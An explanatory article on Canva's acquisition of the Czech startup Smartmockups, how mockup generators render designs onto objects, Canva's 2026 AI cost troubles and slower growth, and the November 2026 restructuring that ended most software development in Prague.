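# Canva's closure of software development in Prague, November 2026

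## Smartmockups and Canva's Prague unit, 2016 to 2025

In November 2026 the Czech technology site Lupa.cz reported that Canva, an Australian online design software company, was in effect ending software development in Prague. Sedlák's *Trh s AI má další oběť* ("The AI market has another victim") reported that Canva employed about 50 people there and gave notice to nearly all of them. The cuts were part of a worldwide restructuring. *Canva to restructure operations, affecting 22% of workforce as growth slows* (Betz, 2026) reported that it affected 1,271 people, or 22% of Canva's workforce, through layoffs, changed roles and requests to relocate.

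Canva launched in 2013, founded by Melanie Perkins, its chief executive, with Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams. Its head office is in Sydney. Its website and app let people with no design training make presentations, posters, documents and social-media graphics by dragging text and pictures onto templates. The company is still privately held, according to Fortune's *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (2026), so much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from figures it gives to journalists.

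Most Canva users pay nothing. Capital Brief, a business news site, reported in April 2026 that Canva had more than 250 million monthly users and over 31 million paying subscribers, or about one in eight. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes the free users as the pool from which Canva draws paying customers. Large organisations can buy a version with central account management and bulk pricing. Quartz (2026) reported that this business was worth $500 million in annual recurring revenue, and that Canva's total revenue for 2025 was $4 billion. Canva also charges for heavy use of its AI tools, with a small free allowance and a $100-a-month tier above it. Its $42 billion valuation is based on secondary share sales, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones.

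The Prague unit worked on one feature within this business, the mockup, which is a realistic picture of a product, such as a T-shirt, mug or box, with the user's own design on it. According to Canva's help page *Create mockups using images or designs*, a crown icon marks the mockups that only paying customers can use, which makes them one of many small inducements to subscribe. None of the revenue figures above shows separately what mockups earned, so the unit's financial value to Canva is unknown.

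### The startup from Liberec

Lukáš Zajíc, a designer, and Ondřej Nekvinda, whom English-language sources usually call "Andrew", founded Smartmockups in 2016 in Liberec, in the north of the Czech Republic. Their tool made product pictures for people selling online. Before such tools, someone selling a printed mug had to either print one and photograph it or know how to fake the picture in professional software.

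Zajíc described versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Smartmockups in launch notes on *Lukáš Zajíc*, his profile on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. Version 2.0 was a downloadable app with more than 500 templates, and he promoted it as requiring neither Photoshop nor Sketch, two standard graphics programs. Version 3.0, released about a year later, ran online and had more than 1,000 templates. The library later grew to more than 6,000 types of mockup, according to Mergr's *Smartmockups s.r.o. Overview*, an entry in a database of company deals. The move to the browser probably made the company easier for Canva to absorb, since Canva's own editor runs there too.

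EU-Startups' *Global design platform Canva acquires two word class European innovators* reports that Smartmockups users, who ranged from people starting small online shops to Fortune 500 companies, made more than 3 million mockups in 2020, a little over 8,000 a day. The count came from the startup itself, according to Tech.eu's *Graphic design platform Canva acquires two European tech startups*.

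Canva announced on 22 February 2021 that it was buying Smartmockups and a second company, Kaleido.ai of Vienna. Bloomberg Law's *Australia's Canva Buys European Design Startups to Fuel Growth* (2021) reported the news the same day. Kaleido made remove.bg and Unscreen, which removed the backgrounds from photographs and videos. Its tools processed more than 100 million backgrounds a month, handling about as many pictures in a day as Smartmockups' users had made in all of 2020. Tech.eu reported that Kaleido also planned to hire another 30 people in Vienna, but gave no comparable figure for Liberec.

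Canva did not disclose what it paid, according to MergerLinks' *Canva to acquire Smartmockups and Kaleido* (2021) and Startup Daily's *Canva buys two design startups after doubling its monthly users*. In its account of Kaleido, EU-Startups gave an estimate between the high double-digit and low triple-digit millions, without a currency, but nobody gave a separate figure for Smartmockups.

Canva's managers gave two somewhat different reasons for buying. Seb Ruiz, then head of apps and integrations, told EU-Startups that Canva wanted a wider range of tools for creating, editing and publishing content, and that both startups brought talent as well as products. Obrecht, the chief operating officer, described the deal to Startup Daily as an investment in "the design AI and automation space". In the same article, Ruiz counted the background remover among Canva's AI tools and the mockup generator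 among its "design automation features". Canva was therefore already describing mockups as automation when it bought the company, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Nekvinda argued that the pandemic had pushed shoppers online, with 36% of consumers now buying there, up from 28% before it, and that all the new online shops needed pictures of their goods. Joining Canva would put the tool in front of far more sellers. Canva had just passed 50 million monthly users, twice as many as a year earlier.

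Both startups were to keep operating autonomously from their existing locations, following the model of Pexels and Pixabay, two free photo libraries that Canva had bought in 2019. The arrangement later changed for Smartmockups. Its tool became part of Canva's editor, and Canva began advertising the jobs in Prague instead of Liberec.

Welcome to the Jungle's *Canva CZ*, a page on a jobs site, gives two dates for the purchase. Its short biography of Nekvinda places the purchase three years after the founding in 2016, which would mean 2019, while the company history further down gives 2021. News reports from February 2021 confirm that 2021 is correct.

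### How a flat logo ends up on a mug

A mockup generator takes a flat image and produces a picture of an object that appears to have the image on it. The hard part is fitting the image to the object's geometry, which designers long did by hand. Adobe Research's *AI-powered Mockup feature lets designers visualize logos and decals* (2023) describes the two usual methods. Designers could find or build a three-dimensional model of the object and map the image onto it with a separate tool, or they could warp the image with two-dimensional tools until it looked right and repeat the work after every small change to the object, the design or the camera angle.

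A template library saves the user this work because a specialist does it once for each template. For a mug, the specialist prepares a blank one and records how a flat image should lie on it. The user then chooses the mug and adds a picture, and the software repeats the recorded steps. Companies in this trade employ artists as well as programmers because someone has to make thousands of blank objects.

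The blank object can be a photograph or a 3D model. A 3D model is a mesh of small flat triangles that approximate the object's surface. In addition to its position, each corner of a triangle has two numbers, called u and v, which specify a point on a flat rectangular image called the texture. The software places the design in the texture, and the u and v values determine where each part of the design appears on the object.

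A mug 8 cm across has a radius R of 4 cm and a circumference of about 25 cm, so a logo 8 cm wide covers a little under a third of the circumference. If u runs from 0 to 1 around the mug and the logo is in the middle, facing the camera, it extends from about u = 0.34 to u = 0.66.

The 8 cm logo looks narrower to the camera because the mug's surface curves away at the sides. A point at distance s from the logo's centre, measured along the surface, lies at an angle of s/R radians round the mug. Seen from straight ahead and far away, it appears R × sin(s/R) from the centre. Brightness also falls towards the sides. In the simplest model of a matt surface lit from the direction of the camera, it is proportional to the cosine of the same angle.

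| Distance from the logo's centre along the mug | Angle round the mug | Distance from the centre in the picture | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0° | 0 cm | 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 14° | 0.99 cm | 0.97 |
| 2 cm | 29° | 1.92 cm | 0.88 |
| 3 cm | 43° | 2.73 cm | 0.73 |
| 4 cm | 57° | 3.37 cm | 0.54 |

The logo therefore appears about 6.7 cm wide instead of 8. The centimetre nearest the middle keeps almost its full width, while the outermost centimetre shrinks to 0.64 cm. If the camera points down at the mug at an angle of 20 degrees, the logo's straight bottom edge also appears as a curve that sags by about 0.6 cm in the middle. People notice at once when a logo pasted on flat lacks these distortions, even if they can't say what is wrong.

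The software then adds light and shadow by multiplying the design's colour at each point by the brightness there. A red with RGB values of 200, 30 and 30 stays the same in the middle of the mug and darkens to about 108, 16 and 16 at the logo's edge. A photograph of a plain white mug already contains the shading, so the software can multiply the design by that and needs no formula for light. Highlights on a glossy glaze lie on top of the print, so the software has to add them back over it separately.

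Cloth is harder than china because no simple formula describes a T-shirt's shape. *Realistic Fabric Wrinkles in Real-Time*, Baloch's tutorial for web developers, explains a common shortcut called displacement mapping, which needs no 3D model. The template includes a height map, a greyscale image of the shirt's folds, and the software shifts each point of the design according to the grey value there. In a typical version, mid-grey leaves the design in place, while lighter and darker greys shift it in opposite directions. If the maximum setting is 20 pixels and grey runs from 0 to 1, a value of 0.7 moves that part of the design by 20 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 4 pixels. These shifts make straight lines in the design ripple along the folds.

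The last step is rendering, or computing the finished picture. Developers do this inside a web page with WebGL, a programming interface that lets the page send drawing work to the computer's graphics processor. The processor receives the mesh and the texture and calculates where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen. For every pixel inside a triangle, it looks up the matching point of the texture, applies the light and writes the colour. It handles many pixels at once, so the picture can update as the user works. When the user changes the logo, only the texture changes, and the mug's mesh can stay the same. IMG.LY's *3D Mockup Editor*, the documentation for a commercial product of this kind, describes a preview that refreshes automatically as the design changes.

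WebGL now has a successor, WebGPU. Conffab's *Figma Rendering* quotes engineers at Figma, another maker of browser-based design software, who value WebGPU because it reports errors more clearly and lets them move more general calculations from the main processor to the graphics processor. With either technology, the user's browser has to download each model before drawing it, so the people who build the mugs need to make them look convincing with as few triangles and as small a texture as possible.

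Machine learning can remove the need for a prepared template. Adobe's researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from a single photograph, how far each point is from the camera. Their software uses those distances to build a surface and wrap the design round it, so any photograph of a mug can be used. Mugs were difficult because people know they are round, but the network predicted squashed ovals, and the designs came out flattened. In the example above, the edges of the logo would not narrow as they should, because the network underestimated how quickly the surface turns away. The researchers responded with a larger set of training pictures, showing the kinds of object that customers were likely to use. When they described the work in December 2023, they still considered matching the light in a photograph and handling very complicated shapes to be open problems.

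### What the Prague unit made

Canva's job advertisements and recruitment profiles, where the unit is sometimes called Canva CZ, give the fullest public picture of the unit and its work before the cuts. Sedlák's report does not break the dismissals down by team, and no such breakdown has come to light elsewhere. The advertisements show which posts Canva wanted to fill and where, but not whether it filled them.

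Canva CZ's core product was the mockup generator inside Canva, which it managed, according to the Welcome to the Jungle profile. Users could reach the generator from Canva's homepage and from within the editor. An older job advertisement, Canva's *Product manager for Smartmockups product*, described these two entry points as the group's main concern. It also stressed making mockups easy to find, which is a problem for a feature inside a very large program because most users will never look for it.

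The earliest staffing details come from an advertisement for a technical lead, which a Czech jobs site relisted in May 2025. The text must be older, because it mentions 85 million Canva users, and the company was advertising 200 million by October 2024. The technical lead would head a team of four Smartmockups engineers automating the creation of images and videos. The team worked remotely across the Czech Republic and Slovakia, with an optional rented WeWork office in Prague. The advertised salary was 120,000 to 160,000 Czech crowns a month, which was probably out of date by 2025.

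Three job advertisements from autumn 2024 show how the engineering had developed. All three still listed Smartmockups as the employer, more than three years after Canva bought the company.

Canva's *Senior Frontend Engineer*, from September, advertised a job writing the part of the mockup tool that runs in the user's browser. The engineer would work inside the Canva editor, which the advertisement called a "complex space", where a new feature could easily break something that belonged to another team. Canva's *Engineering Manager (Frontend)*, from October, described the Prague team as the owner of the whole Mockups product. The manager was to lead four to eight engineers and coordinate with product teams in Australia. The advertisement listed WebGL, WebGPU, generative AI and WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run code from languages such as Rust at close to full speed. The team worked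 with an image library, 3D graphics and video, so it evidently used more than one of the methods described above, though Canva did not explain which mockups used which method.

The October advertisement for a machine-learning post went furthest beyond the original product. According to Canva's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, the new engineer would build features for all of Canva's users, such as one that turns a flat picture into a 3D model. This is more ambitious than wrapping a logo round a mug, because the software has to invent the sides of the object that the picture does not show. The Czech team was also working on several 3D products that Canva had not yet launched. Outscal's *Java Backend Engineer* also lists a back-end role for Mockups in Prague.

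StartupJobs' *Canva*, the company's profile on a Czech jobs site, is the best source on the artists and managers. It introduces sixteen employees by first name. Seven are engineers, including a technical lead, and one is a software tester. The others include an art director, a 3D designer, a head of content, a product lead and a personnel specialist. The profile isn't a full staff list, but the mix fits a product that depended on a library as much as on code. According to the Welcome to the Jungle profile, Nekvinda stayed on after the purchase as country lead, mainly responsible for the engineering teams. One of those teams was called Mockup Experience, and a second product manager joined in March 2023.

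The Prague unit probably had between 40 and 50 people in 2025, but the sources differ on the number. The product manager's advertisement gave "almost 40". StartupJobs gives 50, in a paragraph nearly identical to one in Canva's *Senior 3D Designer* (2025), an advertisement of 8 October 2025 that gives 40. Either the unit grew during the following year or one of the two texts was out of date. Lupa.cz also gives a figure of about 50, for November 2026.

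Canva also advertised jobs in Prague that had little to do with mockups. One advertisement, *Senior Technical Program Manager* (October 2024), was for a post coordinating generative AI work in Canva's AI Research group. Candidates could work remotely from Austria, Germany or Britain as well as from the Czech Republic, so the advertisement is not evidence that Prague had a generative AI team.

The evidence for photo editing work in Prague is stronger. In March 2025, Canva's *Senior Computer Vision Engineer* (2025) advertised a job there training models for AI-based photo editing, in a team called Photo AI. In December, Canva's *Senior Frontend Engineer (Graphics & WebGL)* (2025) advertised a Prague job in the same team, building editing effects that respond quickly in the browser. Neither advertisement mentions other countries. Photo AI was part of Canva's wider Multimedia group, though, and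 it is unknown how many of its members worked in Prague. If several did, the development that Canva ended in 2026 included more than work that grew out of Smartmockups.

### The turn to 3D in October 2025

In the autumn of 2025 Canva changed how it described the Prague group. The advertisement of 8 October was for a designer in the "Mockups group" who would produce 3D content and mentor two colleagues. Six days later Canva advertised for a senior 3D designer again. The new advertisement, Canva's *Senior 3D Designer* (2025), called the group "3D & Mockups" and did not mention mentoring. Canva now wanted an expert in Blender, a free 3D modelling program, who would automate part of the 3D designers' work by writing scripts to speed up production and trying to make 3D objects with AI methods that did not yet exist in the industry.

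A third advertisement, Canva's *3D Designer* (2025), followed on 23 October and was for a mid-level post with more conventional duties. The designer would make models, textures, lighting and finished images of the products Canva prints for customers, from business cards to packaging and clothing, and prepare them for WebGL. The immediate team consisted of two other 3D designers, a graphic specialist, an art director and a head of content. This work links mockups to sales most directly, since customers are presumably more likely to order a printed card if they can see it first.

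Both later advertisements carry the same description of the group. It was "leading Canva's 3D creation efforts from Europe", and its future was "deeply rooted in 3D", although mockups remained part of its foundation. Over the coming year it would be "expanding our capabilities" to support a broad range of design work. The description gives no target for staff, so this expansion does not necessarily mean more jobs. It is also recruitment copy, whose writers had good reason to make the group sound central. Still, Canva was paying to recruit for this work, and three advertisements within about two weeks are hard to reconcile with a plan, at that date, to shut the group down.

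Canva kept recruiting in Prague into 2026. In July, it advertised for someone to look after the Prague office, which by then occupied three joined buildings on Na Příkopě, a main shopping street in the city centre (Canva, *Workplace Experience Specialist*, 2026). On 15 August, less than three months before the restructuring, it advertised for another graphics engineer in Prague. The engineer would join a 3D team that had built its own browser renderer and the supporting systems for processing scenes and storing models, and the job came with "real influence over technical direction" (Canva, *Senior Frontend Engineer*, 2026).

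## Canva's slower growth and AI costs, January to October 2026

Canva advertised for a graphics engineer in Prague on 15 August 2026, just after telling investors that it would grow more slowly that year than planned. Revenue was still rising by about a quarter a year, and Canva said it had been profitable for nine years, the Czech technology site CDR.cz reported in *Canvu používají stovky milionů lidí. Přesto teď firma zažívá své nejtěžší období* (2026). The problem was new AI features, which cost far more to run than Canva had expected.

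### Revenue at the end of 2025

Canva's annual recurring revenue reached $4 billion by the end of December 2025, up $500 million from about two months earlier, according to Conrad in *‘We're Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*. Annual recurring revenue is what a company's subscribers would pay over a year at their current rate. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* puts the growth in Canva's annual recurring revenue at more than 40%.

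Fortune and Quartz both gave the $4 billion as revenue for 2025, but later figures make that unlikely. Canva's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $921.9 million, 25.2% more than a year earlier, so revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $736 million. To reach $4 billion, the other three quarters of 2025 would have had to average almost $1.1 billion, well above even the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in 2025 was probably a little over $3 billion. The $4 billion looks high even as an annualized rate, since four quarters like the second quarter of 2026 add up to only $3.7 billion. Canva may count contracts in its recurring revenue figure before they show up in quarterly revenue, which would explain part of the gap.

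Canva's paying users grew by about 4 million, or roughly 15%, during 2025, while Conrad puts the growth in all monthly users at 20%. The number of free users was therefore growing slightly faster than the number of paying users, which mattered little as long as free users cost almost nothing to serve.

### Canva AI 2.0

Canva launched Canva AI 2.0 on 16 April 2026 at its annual event in Los Angeles. Since early 2023 it had offered generative AI as separate tools that each did one thing, such as making a picture or a presentation. In the new version, a user described a job in ordinary language, and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps) used Canva's tools to do it. Fortune gave the example of an agent that searches the web overnight for technology news, works out what is trending, and writes and schedules social-media posts about it. The system could also remember how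 a person worked and draw on material in Gmail, Slack and Zoom.

This took two years of engineering. Canva's developers had to turn every feature of the editor into an API call, a command that another program can issue, so that the agents could operate it. These features presumably included the mockup generator. If so, an agent could now help with the problem that had occupied the Smartmockups team by finding the generator for users who had never looked for it.

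Obrecht told journalists, "Now we become an AI platform with design tools." Canva's press release, which TechIntelPro published as *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How the World Designs and Works* (2026), called the new Canva "the system where work gets done". The Information's *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* reported that Canva expected the rollout to drive paid subscriptions. The rollout began with a preview for the first million people who found it on Canva's homepage, fewer than one user in 200.

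### Why each AI request costs money

Ordinary subscription software is profitable because serving one more customer costs very little. Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, said in *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that AI was ending this "zero marginal cost" business. Every time someone asks a generative model for a poster, processors in a data centre must do a large amount of calculation, known as inference. A software company that uses another company's model pays the supplier according to use, while its own subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and its free users pay nothing.

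An example with invented numbers shows how quickly AI costs can reduce profit. Suppose a design company has 800 users, of whom 100 pay $10 a month. Storage and other ordinary costs are 5 cents per user. The company then adds an AI assistant that costs 10 cents per task. Each free user gives it 5 tasks a month, and each subscriber gives it 30. In the last column, the company has cut the cost of a task to 1 cent, but everyone uses the assistant three times as much.

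| Per month (invented numbers) | No AI | 10 cents a task | 1 cent a task, three times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ordinary costs | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| AI tasks by free users | $0 | $350 | $105 |
| AI tasks by subscribers | $0 | $300 | $90 |
| Left over | $960 | $310 | $765 |

At 10 cents a task, the assistant uses up about two-thirds of the company's previous surplus, and free users account for more than half of the AI bill. A subscriber who makes over 100 requests a month costs the company more than the subscription fee. The company could still make more than before if enough free users subscribed because of the assistant. Each new subscriber would bring in $10 but also make 25 more requests, for a net gain of $7.50, so the company would need 87 new subscribers, or one free user in eight, to restore its previous surplus. At 1 cent a task,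 it would need only 22.

Obrecht described the same problem at Canva. According to Dong Jing's *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, he told colleagues that serving Canva's huge number of free users had cost very little before AI, but that AI had raised those costs sharply. In December 2026 he told Gordon (2026), in *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI*, "We tried to squeeze an AI model into a software-as-a-service model". He also said Canva had not understood how much people, particularly free users, would use the product.

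Perkins told Osmonbekov by email in August that Canva had cut the cost of a task by nearly 90% since April. Users of Canva AI were also making three times as many designs as with the previous version. The two figures have different starting points, so multiplying them does not give Canva's saving. If use was growing, though, the total bill must have fallen by less than 90%.

Figma had the same problem in the same weeks. It wasn't charging customers for AI tools still in testing, so it covered the cost of running them. Its free-cash-flow margin, the share of revenue left as cash after running costs and investment, fell from 27% in the first quarter to 14% in the second. Canva had chosen to hold back its AI tools instead, which slowed its growth.

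### The August forecast and the lower valuations

Dina (2026) reports in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* that Canva's second-quarter revenue missed its internal target. The Australian Financial Review reported on 3 August that the company had cut its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20%, a difference of about $300 million if 2025 revenue was about $3 billion. Revenue grew by 25.2% in the second quarter. If first-quarter growth was similar, the new forecast implied that growth would slow to an average of about 15% in the second half of the year.

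Perkins gave the cost of AI as the reason. She told Osmonbekov that demand for the new features had "significantly exceeded" expectations, and that Canva had decided to slow the rollout while it rebuilt the system and reduced the cost of each task. Fewer people would see the features meant to turn them into subscribers.

Within two weeks, Blackbird and Airtree, two of Canva's earliest backers, cut their valuation of the company by 17%, from $42 billion to $34.9 billion. Canva's own independent valuation had fallen more sharply over the past year, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion. Dina points out that this second valuation sets the price at which employees can sell their shares, so the fall reduced what they could get for them. Gordon reported in December that the index company MSCI had since valued Canva at $27.5 billion, based on brokers' quotes.

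Canva was also considering a stock-market listing. Hernandez, an outside analyst, thought the listing might come in 2027 and that Canva was probably protecting its profitability with public investors in mind. His view fits Canva's decision to accept slower growth rather than keep paying for a wider rollout.

The explanation that demand was too high is incomplete. The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* reported in August that more of Canva's users had recently turned to ChatGPT. OpenAI had released an image model in April that was better at useful designs such as posters, and a person familiar with the situation said the change had caught the attention of Canva's executives. Obrecht's account in December also differs from Perkins's. "The product quality just wasn't there," he told Gordon, and Canva had not seen enough usage or conversion to paid plans to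 justify the expense.

Both executives had reasons to favour their own explanations. Perkins was explaining a lower forecast to investors, who would find excess demand the most reassuring cause, and Obrecht was introducing the replacement for the product he criticised. Most likely, free users tried the tools in large numbers, which made them expensive to run, but too few liked the results enough to pay.

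### Outside models and Canva's own

In August Perkins also admitted to investors that Canva had relied too heavily on other companies' models, CDR.cz reported. Yet in April the company had presented its own models as a strength. "We have to own our models", Obrecht told Fortune, citing the service's 265 million monthly users. Canva claimed that its image generator, Lucid Origin, was 5 times faster and 30 times cheaper than comparable leading models, and that its model for turning a picture into a video was 7 times faster and 17 times cheaper.

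Canva had put considerable effort into these models. Its research division grew out of Leonardo.Ai, an Australian image-generation startup that Canva bought in 2024, and had more than 120 people by April. The newsletter Sources reported that Canva had about 300 people in AI research as a whole. It also reported a breakthrough the previous October, when researchers found a way to generate designs in editable layers instead of as one flat image.

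According to Dong, however, the models came too late for the rollout of the new features, and Canva had to use more expensive outside models just as demand rose. The comparisons Canva published in April may also have covered only part of the cost. They concerned making and restyling images and video, whereas an agent also has to understand the request and plan the steps.

Canva then put more work into its own technology. By November it had introduced an image model called Craft and a tool called Brush for editing designs. Canva still pays for processors and researchers to run its own model, but it no longer pays a supplier for every request, and it can train a smaller model that does only what a design program needs. In December it began replacing the dozen or more agents of AI 2.0 with a single agent, Cora, which still uses outside models alongside Canva's own. The company says it has now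 cut the cost of delivering AI by more than 90%.

### Jobs before November 2026

Canva's staff had begun to worry about their jobs in the spring, before the forecast was cut. On the company's internal Slack, Obrecht linked to a social-media post about Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had shipped 73 releases in 52 days. "This is the new bar," he wrote, according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*, adding that Canva would not be competitive unless it worked at that speed. He attached a screenshot of a Google search that put Anthropic's workforce at 2,300 to 2,500. Canva had about 5,000 people, and some of them took the message to mean that half as many could do the work.

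Capital Brief reported that he had posted the message "last week". The 52 days fell within February and March, so he posted it on 24 March 2026 at the earliest, and probably in late March or April.

Obrecht deleted the message within hours, after staff responded. Perkins posted her own message to reassure them that things were going well, and a spokesperson told Capital Brief that Canva had no plans for layoffs. The spokesperson's statement may have been true, because although Perkins later wrote that she had spent "months" thinking about the restructuring she announced on 4 November, nothing public shows that planning had begun by the spring.

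Canva was by then hiring more slowly. Obrecht told an audience at Blackbird's Sunrise conference that staff growth would slow to 5%, from 50% in earlier years. Canva was also grading engineers on a seven-level scale of AI skills, according to Capital Brief's *As AI layoffs ravage tech, Cliff Obrecht explains what it takes*. The company denied a newspaper report that jobs were at risk at Leonardo.Ai. Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration* quotes Canva describing the changes there as a faster version of a merger it had already planned.

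Canva had already made some smaller cuts. In March 2025 it laid off ten of its twelve technical writing staff, apparently including the head of the team, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?*. The team wrote internal manuals such as engineering handbooks. About nine months earlier, Canva's founders had urged all employees to use AI in their daily work. Some staff told the Australian Financial Review that they had done so, and that the company had previously said its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs. Internally, Canva did not attribute the redundancies to AI. In 2026 it reportedly cut more than 30 finance jobs, according to Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026).

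These cuts contradict a claim that appeared in November. Stan (2026), in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’*, citing The Information, called the restructuring Canva's first round of job cuts since its founding. Sharecafe's *Canva Cuts Technical Writing Roles Amid AI Push* had already called the technical writers' redundancies the "first known redundancy round". Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, wrote more carefully that Canva had until then avoided a reduction "of this scale". The two earlier rounds eliminated a little over 40 jobs in total, each within a single department, while the November restructuring affected 1,271 people across the company.

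## The November 2026 restructuring and the end of development in Prague

Melanie Perkins announced the restructuring in a note to staff, which Canva also posted in its online newsroom. The note is dated Wednesday 4 November 2026 in Sydney, but it must have gone out while it was still Tuesday in Prague, because Information Age published its story at 10:03 that morning Sydney time, just after midnight in Prague. The time difference also explains why *Canva restructure hits 1,271 roles as growth slows* (Ingham, 2026), written in Britain on 4 November, dates the announcement to the day before.

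Perkins told staff that 2026 had been Canva's hardest year and that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. She had considered alternatives and concluded that "small changes won't be enough". She wanted to "refound" Canva as a company of small teams that make their own decisions, as it had been in its early years. She also wrote that new technology was changing what people create and what they expect from software, though Information Age noted that she did not mention generative AI directly.

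Perkins did not say how many of the 1,271 affected staff would leave, how many would change roles and how many Canva would ask to move to central hubs. According to Ingham, she also did not break the total down by country or type of work. Canva would not tell Information Age how many jobs it was cutting. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) mentions two other Australian software companies, Atlassian, which cut 1,600 jobs in March, and WiseTech Global, which announced 2,000 cuts. Those figures count only lost jobs, so comparing them with Canva's total, which includes people who kept their jobs, is unreliable.

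### One product organisation and fewer specialists

Canva merged its Product, Growth and Platform teams into one organisation called Product Org. At software companies, product teams usually build features, growth teams try to attract users and turn them into paying customers, and platform teams maintain the technology other teams use. Perkins wrote that improving one part of Canva often meant dealing with all three, with "more handovers and coordination than necessary". The company had already tried many ways to simplify this in recent years.

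This problem could have affected mockups. Suppose the Prague unit wanted to show everyone who finished a T-shirt design a picture of the printed shirt. Product engineers would have to find room for it in the editor. Growth staff would want a say in whether free users saw the mockups reserved for subscribers, and platform engineers might have to make sure that millions of extra 3D models loaded quickly. If any of these groups had more urgent work, the feature would have to wait.

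Canva also merged narrow specialisms into broader jobs, removed layers of management and combined overlapping responsibilities. The move to broader jobs could have counted against the Prague unit's 3D designers and graphics engineers, because few other parts of a design company need their skills every day. But Perkins gave no breakdown by type of work, so there is no direct evidence that Canva considered 3D too narrow.

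The last change was to where staff would work. Sydney would become the main base for more product teams and for other jobs that depend on close collaboration, and Canva would ask some staff to move. The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that most hybrid staff would spend two to three days a week in the office from January 2027. The exact number would depend on local requirements (Keys, *Canva to lay off workers, require return to offices*, 2026). An older Canva advertisement for a job in Austria, *Data Labeler (m/f/x)*, had promised applicants "choice in where and how you work".

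Everyone directly affected would receive a calendar invitation to an individual meeting with a senior manager. People who were leaving would keep their work email and Slack accounts only until the end of that week. Most of them would lose their accounts before the all-staff meeting where Canva planned to discuss the changes, which was set for 10 November according to Information Age, or 11 November according to Keys.

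### What Lupa.cz reported about Prague

Sedlák reported in Lupa.cz that the restructuring would also affect Canva's Czech development centre, which was "in essence" ending. Canva had employed about 50 people in Prague. The overwhelming majority of them had received notice and had a few days to leave.

Lupa.cz cites its own information only for the statement that the centre was ending. Sedlák states the number of employees, the notices and the deadline without a source. These details may come from the same informants, since Perkins's note has no figures for individual countries. The article quotes nobody from Canva about Prague. It includes a photograph of Nekvinda and Zajíc but doesn't quote either of them.

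The number of employees is credible because Canva's own recruitment pages had put it at between 40 and 50. The other claims have less support. "In essence" suggests that something would remain, and "the overwhelming majority" suggests that a few people had not received notice, but neither phrase shows whether Canva was keeping a small team, moving some people elsewhere or leaving a few staff to close the office.

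Sedlák's article links to Perkins's note, so it appeared on or after 4 November. It probably appeared that same week, because staff still had a few days left and Canva was closing departing employees' accounts at the end of the week. The two deadlines may well be the same. If so, "a few days to leave" means that people had to stop work and hand back their access within days, not that their employment ended that quickly.

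There is also some doubt about whether the notices were formal. The word in the article, *výpověď*, is the legal term for the written notice that Czech law requires, but Czechs also use it loosely for being laid off. Stan reports that the timing of Canva's talks with affected staff would vary with local rules, so some people in Prague may have learned that they were losing their jobs before they received written notice.

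### The size of the Prague cut

If 1,271 people were 22% of Canva, the company had about 5,800 employees, or between about 5,650 and 5,910 allowing for rounding in the percentage. Capital Brief had put the number at about 5,000 in the spring. Hiring at the 5% a year that Obrecht had announced would add only about 250 people, so the earlier figure was probably out of date or heavily rounded.

With 50 people, Prague had about 0.9% of Canva's workforce. Even if Canva had dismissed all 50, they would have been just under 4% of the affected staff. With 40 people, the lower figure in the recruitment pages, the shares would be 0.7% and about 3%. The closure was a small part of the restructuring, and its savings can't have made much difference to a company with quarterly revenue of more than $900 million.

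In Prague, however, nearly all of the 50 people received notice. If Canva had spread the changes evenly, they would have affected about 11 people there, some of whom would have kept their jobs in a new role or another city. Separate decisions about individual jobs would not easily explain this difference. Canva most likely decided to end the Prague operation as a whole, because of its location, the products it worked on or both.

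### Why distance from Sydney mattered

Perkins wrote that working across 37 countries had brought "enormous benefits and talent" but had "made it harder to bring the right people together to solve complex problems". The Prague unit had this difficulty because it shared the editor with many other teams and had to coordinate with colleagues in Australia.

In November, Prague is ten hours behind Sydney. When an engineer in Prague writes to a colleague in Sydney at 10 a.m., it is 8 p.m. there. If the colleague replies at 9 a.m. the next morning, it is 11 p.m. in Prague, and the engineer reads the answer the following day. A problem that needs three such exchanges takes three days, while two people in the same office might settle it in a morning. In the European summer the difference is eight hours, but the working day in Sydney still ends at about the time the one in Prague starts.

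The distance from Sydney mattered less while Smartmockups was a separate website, because its developers could change the code without asking anyone in Australia. Once Canva had built the mockup generator into its editor, the Prague engineers had far more users, but they also had to make sure that their changes worked with everyone else's.

A good argument against this explanation is that the Prague unit already came close to what Perkins wanted, which was small teams that owned what they built and worked face to face. The unit had engineers, designers and product managers for one product, with an office in the city centre. Bringing people together would not by itself have required closing the unit.

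Perkins also did not propose moving everyone to Sydney. She wrote of "more" product teams, and hybrid staff were to attend their local offices, so Canva evidently intended to keep offices elsewhere. Prague's distance from Sydney made it more vulnerable, but Canva must have had another reason for closing development there. The unit may have been too small to become a hub, or Canva may have decided to spend less on mockups and 3D. If Canva did decide to spend less, it changed its mind quickly, since it was still recruiting for the 3D team in August.

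### Vienna and Canva's other European sites

The closest comparison to Prague is Canva's Vienna operation, which grew out of Kaleido, a company Canva bought together with Smartmockups. *Canva Austria GmbH*, an undated company profile on the Austrian jobs site devjobs.at, lists between 50 and 249 employees, so Vienna was at least as large as Prague and possibly several times larger. Canva's advertisement for a data labeler, who marks up examples for training AI models, described Austria as home to part of the company's European operations.

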